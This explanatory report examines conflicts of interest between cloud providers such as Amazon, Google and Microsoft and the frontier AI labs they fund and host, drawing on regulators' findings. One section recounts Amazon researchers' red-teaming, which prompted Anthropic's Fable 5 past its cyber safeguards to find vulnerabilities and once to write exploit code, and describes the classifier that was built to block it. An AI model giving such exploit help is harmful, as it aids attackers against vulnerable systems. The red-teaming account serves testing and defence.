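# Conflicts of interest when cloud providers host or compete with frontier AI labs

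## How are cloud providers tied to the frontier labs they host?

Amazon is one of the largest investors in Anthropic. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards of Anthropic's new AI model, Fable 5. A day later, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a more powerful related model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

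Amazon is a cloud provider that rents out computing power and resells software from its data centres through Amazon Web Services (AWS). The other large cloud providers are Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, is a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable general AI models. Frontier labs need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train models and run them for customers, and they rent most of these chips. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, ahead of its stock market listing in November. The prospectus is clearly the best evidence on these ties, because the public had previously known the contracts between labs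 and cloud providers mostly from announcements and leaks.

A conflict of interest exists when someone trusted to judge impartially has another interest that could sway the judgement, whether or not it does. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict as soon as a patient asks her to choose between that company's drug and another, even if she picks the better drug. A claim of bias, meaning that the interest did change the judgement, needs separate evidence, such as a pattern of one-sided judgements or a finding that outsiders cannot reproduce. Amazon had a conflict of interest because of what it owned and sold when Jassy spoke about Fable 5, but that doesn't establish whether his warning was right.

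Anthropic also uses the term "conflicts of interest" about its partners, but more loosely. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that Anthropic warned in a draft of the prospectus that its reliance on a few companies "could give rise to conflicts of interest" and hurt its access to computing power. This is a commercial worry, since nobody expects a supplier to be impartial about its own prices. The stricter sense of the term applies only when other people rely on the supplier's judgement.

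### The roles one provider can hold

A cloud provider supplies a lab with computing power, so it wants the lab to grow, buy more and stay. If it is also an investor, it wants the lab's shares to rise. Many providers also resell the lab's models to their own cloud customers, billing them and keeping a fee before passing the rest to the lab. A reseller wants the models to sell well, preferably through its own platform rather than the lab's website or another cloud. Sales through the three big clouds made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Reuters estimated that in 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar that passed through them.

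The provider may buy the lab's models for its own use, in which case it wants low prices and reliable service. It may also develop rival models, and then it has reason to want the lab's models to do less well than its own. Anthropic's prospectus describes the big clouds as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

Labs also trust some cloud providers to test their models and to use them before general release. Providers test models by red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers usually look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with dangerous tasks). Amazon's researchers were red-teaming Fable 5 within days of its release on 9 June 2026. Amazon and Microsoft had also had early access to a Mythos model through Project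 Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations use these models in defensive security work. Testers have an incentive to find problems, because a search that finds nothing brings little recognition. A tester that also sells the model has a further interest in keeping its own customers out of trouble. Any organisation other than the developer that tests a model is a third-party evaluator, but it is independent only if it has no stake in the result. Amazon has a stake, so it is a third-party evaluator but not an independent one.

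Finally, a provider that advises government wants officials to keep trusting it, especially when those officials also buy its services. After the June episode, Amazon told GeekWire that it serves many public sector customers and that it is "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks".

Amazon held all seven roles towards Anthropic at once. Five of them would have been ordinary business on their own, but they became a conflict of interest because Amazon also did the testing and advising.

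### Money paid and money promised

Press accounts of these deals often confuse money an investor has already paid with money it has promised conditionally. In April 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later. Reuters' *Amazon to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic* (2026) noted that the later investment depended on commercial milestones and that Amazon had already invested $8 billion since 2023. Two months later, Gizmodo's *Why Would Amazon’s CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?* described the whole $25 billion as money Amazon had already invested, although most of it had only been promised.

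By October Amazon had paid Anthropic about $18 billion and could still provide up to $15 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' reading of the prospectus. Amazon's quarterly report also lists $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). $5 billion of that probably dates from May, when Anthropic counted that sum from Amazon in a funding round, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026), a personal blog post that relays the company's announcement. Some accounts of the prospectus, including NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, list $13 billion paid, an option on $20 billion more and a further $15 billion of financing. Adding up all three would almost certainly count the same money twice, because the April terms ($8 billion, $5 billion and $20 billion) and the October terms ($18 billion and $15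 billion) both total $33 billion.

Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic by October 2026 and promised another $20 billion. In November it bought $10 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian report that relays TechCrunch. Under the terms NDTV Profit describes, that purchase should cut the outstanding promise to about $10 billion. Microsoft came later, announcing in November 2025 that it and the chipmaker Nvidia planned to invest up to $15 billion between them, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*, which relays Reuters. Microsoft also joined the private sale a year later. Google and Nvidia bought $20 billion of the $26 billion in shares on offer, leaving $6 billion for Microsoft and four other companies.

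Amazon and Google set different conditions for paying the rest of their investments in Anthropic, and the difference bears on what each investor wants. Amazon releases its remaining funds as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity, while Google releases its funds as Anthropic reaches set revenues, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to meeting them.

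On paper, the investments are now worth far more than they cost. In April, Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at about $74 billion, based on a company value of $380 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. When trading opened on 19 November, investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Estimates of Amazon's share vary with the date and with how they count its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. In October, Bloomberg put the share at roughly 9%, with notes that could add another 11%. Sostav gives 14.7% after the listing. The investment agreement sets a ceiling of 12%, but Amazon may waive it.

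NDTV Profit and Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* both report from the registration statement that Amazon has neither a director nor an observer on Anthropic's board, and that its shares carry no votes. Some other reports have wrongly put Amazon on the board. Google's shares carry no votes either. Anthropic's founders, who hold a special class of share, control the company together with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects to take over once enough founders have left. Any hold Amazon has on Anthropic comes through contracts.

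The largest sums are in the computing contracts, under which the lab pays the cloud provider. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), citing an amended filing of early November, reports that Anthropic has committed to buy at least $121.3 billion of computing from Google, $110.0 billion from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft. Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the providers deliver. The Amazon contract runs to April 2036, and Anthropic can cancel it only if Amazon materially breaches it.

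In May, The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* relayed a report by The Information of a deal well above the minimum that Anthropic later disclosed. A separate expense may explain part of the gap. Anthropic expects to pay an additional $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's own chips, which Google and other providers are to deliver from 2028 to 2031.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* notes that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has filed for a listing only confidentially. OpenAI therefore has no public filing comparable to Anthropic's, and its entries below rely on The Decoder and are less detailed. A dash means missing information, not zero.

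| Provider and lab | Money paid | Money promised | Computing purchases committed | Resale | Provider's rival models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | About $18bn (Oct 2026) | Up to $15bn more (Oct 2026) | At least $110.0bn, to 2036 (Nov 2026) | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Nova | Hindustan Times; Sean |
| Google and Anthropic | About $23bn (Oct 2026), then $10bn of shares (Nov 2026) | $20bn (Oct 2026), less the $10bn since spent on shares | At least $121.3bn, to 2033 (Nov 2026) | Claude on Vertex AI | Gemini | Hindustan Times; Sostav; Sean |
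| Microsoft and Anthropic | Part of a $6bn share purchase by five companies (Nov 2026) | Up to $15bn jointly with Nvidia (Nov 2025) | At least $44.9bn (Nov 2026) | Claude on Microsoft Foundry | MAI | Sostav; Investor.bg; Sean |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Investor; no amount | – | No total; most of about $45bn in server spending expected for 2026 (May 2026) | OpenAI models on Azure; Microsoft keeps all the revenue (May 2026) | MAI | The Decoder |
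| Amazon and OpenAI | – | – | Raised by $100bn (early 2026) | – | Nova | The Decoder |
| Oracle and OpenAI | – | – | $300bn (Sept 2025) | – | None at the frontier | The Decoder |

### A rival developer as host

Amazon and Google build models alongside much larger businesses. Anthropic also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, whose AI arm competes directly with it. SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, and in May it agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, a Tennessee data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Tom's Hardware reported that xAI built the data centre to power its own Grok models.

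According to CIO and Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk’s Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion*, the lease came about because fewer people were using Grok, which left xAI with expensive idle hardware, while Anthropic could not serve its customers properly at peak hours. Either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice, so its headline value is not firm. The reported figure has also changed, from over $40 billion in CIO and Leader's account to up to $84.5 billion in the draft filing that Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) drew on, and up to $120.5 billion in the October prospectus. When Anthropic grows, SpaceX gains rent but loses ground in the market for models, and it has no ten-year minimum to limit its losses if Anthropic leaves.

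### Several clouds at once

Labs spread their work across cloud providers mainly because no single provider can supply enough computing power. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it is consistently short of computing power and that customers ask for more than it can serve. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for its coding and office products took the company by surprise. Anthropic now runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Using several providers also helps labs sell their models, because many businesses prefer to buy through the cloud account they already have. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was the only frontier model on all three of the largest cloud platforms.

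A lab with several cloud hosts can still find it hard to leave any one of them. Anthropic warns investors that moving its work from one provider to another would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its use of computing less efficient. A second or third provider mostly adds capacity and gives the lab some choice about where to place its next order.

Cloud hosts now compete with each other over the same lab. Amazon and Google, for example, both want labs to adopt their own chips. Anthropic called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider" in April, but its minimum commitment to Google is larger than its commitment to Amazon and runs for three years less. Spread evenly over each term, the commitments come to about $17 billion a year for Google and $11 billion for Amazon. Gizmodo speculated that resentment over such deals lay behind Jassy's call.

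Providers that serve several labs also now depend less on any one of them. Microsoft built its AI business around OpenAI but now also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Observer points out that this strengthens Microsoft's position whichever lab pulls ahead. Amazon also supplies both labs. If customers left Claude for an OpenAI model, Amazon would lose money on its Anthropic shares but might recover part of the loss by selling more computing to OpenAI.

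However, every host has a stake in the labs as a group. Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for roughly half of the $2 trillion in future cloud revenue that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had under contract in spring 2026, according to the report that The Decoder relayed. The same report put Anthropic's share of Google's contracted revenue at over 40%. That share is based on the $200 billion figure; using the minimum in the November filing, it would be closer to a quarter. Even then, Google would depend heavily on one customer whose models compete with its own.

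## What can a host see and control, and what have competition authorities found?

Labs and cloud providers keep most of their contract terms secret, so the best evidence on what a host gains comes from regulators that could demand documents. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over agreements and internal papers about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study business practices by compelling companies to answer questions. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the agency's technology staff published their findings in January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

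Staff aggregated or anonymised much of what they found to protect trade secrets, so many of their findings concern "at least one" unnamed partnership. The evidence is also two years old, and the computing contracts of 2026 are many times larger than the ones staff read.

### What a host learns

A lab has to tell its host well in advance how many chips it will need, what kind, and when. FTC staff found that one provider had written internally that its partnership worked as a "crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure. The lab's forecast also reveals roughly how large its next training run will be and when it will start. Encryption cannot hide this, because the host has to know what it is renting out. A contract can limit which of the provider's employees see the forecast and what they may do with it, but outsiders cannot check whether the employees comply.

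Hosts learn release dates because they also resell the models. One partnership effectively barred the lab from launching a model through its own service before the partner's cloud offered it. To prepare for a launch, the provider's engineers need to know the date in advance and probably need early access to the model.

A provider that resells models can also see which customers use which models, and how heavily. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own models on the same platforms. At least one of them compared usage of its own models with usage of outside models and used the comparison in business decisions. A provider can see these figures for every developer on its platform, including those it has never invested in.

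A lab's direct sales through its own API (the interface that lets other companies' software call a model) should be harder for a host to see. Yet one provider could see its partner's direct customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract explicitly required the lab to share financial and performance data. This information came from the terms of the deal, so a provider that only rented out chips might not have had it.

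Cloud providers can also learn about a lab's models by working with it on chip design. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own AI chips and want labs to help improve them. Anthropic, for example, works with Annapurna Labs, the AWS unit that develops Amazon's Trainium chips. When a lab asks for a chip to do a certain calculation faster, it reveals something about how its models work. Staff also found that multiple partnerships gave the provider access to core technology such as models or training methods, sometimes with the right to test or sell it. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and a respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. One provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.

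Encryption does little to protect information the lab has agreed to share. It matters more for what the lab has not agreed to share, above all its customers' conversations and its models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's outputs. A lab can encrypt both in storage and in transit between machines. But chips normally need readable data while they compute, so protection at that stage depends on hardware that prevents the machine's operator from reading its memory, or on rules about which employees can access the machines. Even with both safeguards, the operator can see how many chips are running, for how long, and how much data moves in and out. Labs and providers sometimes describe these protections publicly, but outsiders cannot inspect the settings or see who holds the encryption keys.

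### What a host controls

The host decides how much computing capacity a lab gets beyond what the host has promised by contract. When the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated Microsoft and OpenAI, it concluded from internal documents and OpenAI's submissions that control of computing gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure" on OpenAI (*Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, 2025). Microsoft had done something that affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with certain companies that used other clouds. The CMA deleted the details from the published decision at the companies' request, so readers cannot tell whether Microsoft withheld capacity, enforced a contract or did something else.

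Shortages add to this power. In 2023 one provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods, according to FTC staff. When chips run short, a provider has to divide them among its customers and its own model developers. A contract with guaranteed quantities protects a lab up to the guaranteed amount. If an order beyond that amount arrives late, even the lab may struggle to tell whether the provider had a real shortage or chose to favour someone else.

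Some of the labs received discounts significantly larger than certain ones the providers advertised, although staff could not compare them with what other large customers negotiated privately. A contract can fix the discount for several years, but when that period ends, the provider can ask for a higher price from a lab that would find it expensive to leave.

The provider also sells models to its cloud customers, and it chooses which ones to promote and how to reward its salespeople for selling them. Providers clearly care about these details. One told staff that it had sought equal treatment with the lab's other sales channels on release timing, features, price, sales commissions and marketing. Anthropic now makes almost half its revenue through the three big clouds, so a less prominent place in one of them could cost it a lot. Outsiders can look up which models a platform lists and their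 prices, but they cannot see which model the sales team recommends to an undecided customer.

### Rights written into the deals

Some of a provider's power comes from rights it negotiated as an investor or partner, and Microsoft obtained the most. For years it was the only company allowed to supply OpenAI with computing, and it held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI could still use that property itself, and the licence excluded certain parts, including anything related to artificial general intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

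In January 2025 Microsoft loosened the exclusivity. For most new capacity it kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business first and could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft did not supply. Computing for OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Microsoft. The CMA also examined provisions that required Microsoft's consent to some of OpenAI's commercial plans. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead, for reasons not given in the published decision.

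Amazon's terms with Anthropic were looser. The computing, resale and licensing arrangements were all non-exclusive, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Amazon did gain the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and the right to hear first about any potential change of control so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA disclosed the second right in its *Summary of phase 1 decision* but deleted it from the full text.

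Google held similar consultation rights under a side letter, a separate agreement first signed in October 2022. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that the authority learned of these rights only in April 2024, 18 months later, while it was investigating Amazon. Journalists and customers lack the CMA's legal powers, so they have little chance of knowing what else such letters contain.

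### Spending, switching and the FTC dissent

All three partnerships in the FTC study required the lab to spend a large part of the provider's investment on the provider's own cloud services, which FTC staff called "circular spending". In 2023, Anthropic committed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, as much as Amazon was then investing in it. One provider had said publicly that separate teams handled the investment and the cloud contract, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One provider put a large cloud commitment first in its list of reasons for the partnership.

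Staff also found that labs faced high switching costs, the time and money needed to move to another provider. Spending commitments and exclusivity clauses create some of these costs, and fees for moving stored data out of a cloud may add to them. Other costs are technical, because engineers write software for a particular chip, and Amazon's tools for its own chips work only on those chips. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months later.

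Staff concluded that providers could use sensitive information they learned from a lab to develop competing products. They did not establish that any provider had done so, beyond the plan to train on a partner's outputs. One company's internal document described a risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research.

Two commissioners objected to part of the report. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, voted to publish it but dissented from Section 5, where staff discussed possible effects on access to chips and talent, switching costs and sensitive information. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and he advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns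 but thought the report gave the public more detail about the partnerships than it had before. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025), said their view mattered more because both belonged to the FTC's incoming majority.

Ferguson has a point about the predictions, which staff hedged heavily. His dissent does not extend to Section 4, the part that matters for what a host can see. In that section, staff used the contracts and internal papers to describe the spending requirements and the flow of information.

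### The three UK decisions

The CMA investigated the same three partnerships under merger law. It can review a deal only if the deal creates a "relevant merger situation", which requires two businesses to come under common ownership or control. The lowest level of control that counts is material influence, the ability to meaningfully affect a company's commercial policy. The next level is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is legal control. A rise from one level to the next also meets this requirement. The deal must also be large enough. In 2024, either the target's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. Each decision depended on a different part of this test.

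The CMA decided the Amazon case in September 2024 on the basis of size. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service for which the two companies reached the 25% share. It therefore left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic has since grown so much that it would probably meet the turnover test now. If only 1% of its revenue for the first half of 2026 came from the UK, its UK turnover for those six months would be over £100 million.

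In November 2024, after reviewing a large number of internal documents, the CMA concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google owned non-voting shares, had no seat on Anthropic's board, and provided computing and resale services on non-exclusive terms. It also had consultation rights, but other investors held the same or similar ones.

The Microsoft case was harder because the CMA could act only if Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019, but the CMA had run out of time to review that step. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him days later, after Microsoft had offered jobs to him and his staff. The CMA then opened the case, and concluded that Microsoft had been influential in his return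 but had not driven it. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. The CMA gave weight to OpenAI's new investors, its dealings with other companies and the loosening of Microsoft's exclusivity two months earlier.

Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a campaign group, responded to that outcome by saying that Big Tech had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Microsoft replied that the partnership promoted competition and innovation. Amazon similarly argued that its own investment helped a new competitor enter the market, according to The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*.

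The CMA wrote in its Microsoft decision that the absence of a merger "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". Joel Bamford, its head of mergers, repeated the warning in a post, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. Headlines that described all three partnerships as "cleared" therefore overstated what the CMA found. The CMA was also examining the cloud market. In January 2025 it had provisionally found that Microsoft, AWS and Google held strong positions in supplying AI computing, and its investigation of Microsoft's cloud services was still running that March, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025).

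A conflict of interest would remain even after a full clearance on competition grounds. Authorities reviewing a merger examine whether the provider can steer the lab, but the provider's shares, sales and rival products could sway its own judgement even if the lab ignored all its advice. Google is the clearest case. The CMA found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, and in the same decision described Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as two of the leading models in the market. Google would still have a conflict of interest if someone asked it to judge whether Claude was safe.

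### When OpenAI cut off Cursor

In August 2026 a supplier cut off a customer that a rival had bought. Cursor, a coding tool, lets software developers choose between AI models, including OpenAI's. SpaceX announced in June that it would buy Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, and completed the purchase in August, Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. SpaceX wanted a coding product to compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Fortune (2026), and was already training a model with Cursor.

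On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. The contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts with it before. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks, but refused to supply Cursor with future models in the meantime. The market research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. The facts fit both distrust of SpaceX and a commercial motive, and OpenAI may well have had both.

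A lab that lost its cloud provider would be hurt much more than Cursor was. Developers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, or they can choose another company's model. A lab would have to find many thousands of chips during a shortage, then adapt its software to run on them. The provider would also lose more than OpenAI, which gave up one sales channel. Amazon would risk its stake in Anthropic and years of promised purchases. The closest parallel to Cursor's case is probably Anthropic's data-centre lease from SpaceX, because SpaceX is a competitor and the 90-day notice period is only about two weeks longer than Cursor's.

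### What holds a host back

Cloud providers and labs reply that a host has strong reasons to treat labs fairly. Its contracts oblige it to deliver, and a lab can sue if it doesn't. Cloud companies also depend on a reputation for leaving their customers' data alone. A bank or a retailer that competes with Amazon might leave AWS if it learned that AWS had used its access to harm Anthropic. Labs can also move some of their work, and OpenAI's success in loosening its ties to Microsoft shows that the threat to look elsewhere can win better terms. After the Google decision, Anthropic told the East Anglian Daily Times that it was an independent company despite its partnerships.

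These restraints limit the lab more than the host. In a document that FTC staff read, one provider noted that it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its partner could not pay. A lab that loses its capacity cannot replace it as easily. OpenAI also gained only partial independence from Microsoft, and only after years of exclusivity.

They also work best against abuse that a lab can see. Anthropic and its customers would know within minutes if a provider switched off the chips Anthropic uses. Anthropic would have far more trouble finding out that a product manager there had looked at Claude's usage figures before pricing a rival model.

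## What happened when Amazon reported a flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

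Anthropic notified the US government several times before the release and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic has also claimed that the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Administration officials complained in the same article that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order. In that order, dated 2 June, President Trump told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, S&P Global (2026) reported. The scheme did not yet exist on 9 June, so Anthropic could not have followed it, although it could have delayed the release.

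### From the warning to the shutdown

Within two days of the release, Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Herrera and Nolan say Amazon promptly told Anthropic. They give no date, but Anthropic could have known about the flaw for at most two days before the government heard about it.

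On 11 June, Jassy mentioned the flaw to White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because AI-assisted cyberattacks could damage the financial system. Jassy spoke to him the same day and stressed that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other labs' models. That night Amazon shared a report of its tests with officials, sources told Axios.

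At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to the same article, but Axios did not name them. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Arab News, cites a source who said Jassy was "among tech leaders" who had raised concerns, but it does not name the others either. Without the names, outsiders cannot tell whether these companies had only heard about Amazon's finding or had found flaws themselves, which would be much stronger evidence. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then called a meeting of senior White House officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

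Accounts of Friday, 12 June, differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and gave no further details. A person close to Anthropic gave the same time limit in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The Decoder instead reports that the 90 minutes began with the Commerce Department's letter, which arrived late that afternoon. Axios is probably right about the order, since it had a source at Anthropic and The Decoder was largely summarising other outlets. If so, the deadline passed almost three hours before the letter came.

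Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at Trump's direction. Lutnick told him that Anthropic needed to resolve the issue fast and that a letter imposing export controls was on its way, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

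Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence from his department. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown in Fortune shortly after midnight.

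### How a rule about foreigners took the models from everyone

An export control is a legal restriction on supplying a technology to foreigners. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office would therefore have needed a licence to use Fable 5. The regulations do not count US citizens and lawful residents as foreign nationals, so Lutnick's order left Americans free to use the models in the United States.

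Anthropic could not separate the two groups. A website can usually estimate which country a user is in, and Anthropic already blocked users in China, but a user's location does not establish their citizenship. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic later said in its account of the episode that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It could have applied for licences, but each would have covered particular recipients, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Because it risked criminal penalties, switching off the models was the only safe way to comply. Amazon's own cloud customers lost access to Fable 5, as did Google's and Microsoft's.

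Officials seem to have disagreed about whether the rule was meant to take the models offline for everyone. According to iClarified (2026), which summarises other press reports, they concluded that keeping out foreign governments, companies and individuals was the most direct way to deal with the risk. But the US official who told Axios about Lutnick's calls said that Amodei rang back that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that is right, Lutnick used a rule about foreigners to withdraw a product from the whole market.

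### From the shutdown to the return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday, 16 June, but two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. Amazon had stepped back from the negotiations by then, although Anthropic says Amazon helped both it and the government review the evidence.

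The remaining argument was about whether Anthropic had fixed the flaw. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already resolved everything. Two agencies disagreed and asked for more: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

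On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards. The government could approve each organisation that used it, whereas Fable 5 was for anyone, so the government had to rely on that model's safeguards instead.

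On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that neither model needed a licence any longer. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the standoff at 18 days, which runs to the date of the letter, while Axios puts it at 20, which fits if both 12 June and 1 July are included. Wider access to Mythos 5 took longer because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have it.

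### Doubts about the legal basis

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, normally publishes rules that apply to everyone. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for something. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine the provisions he had cited.

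Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that both legal provisions were a poor fit. One covers military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The other provision, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets agencies set "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

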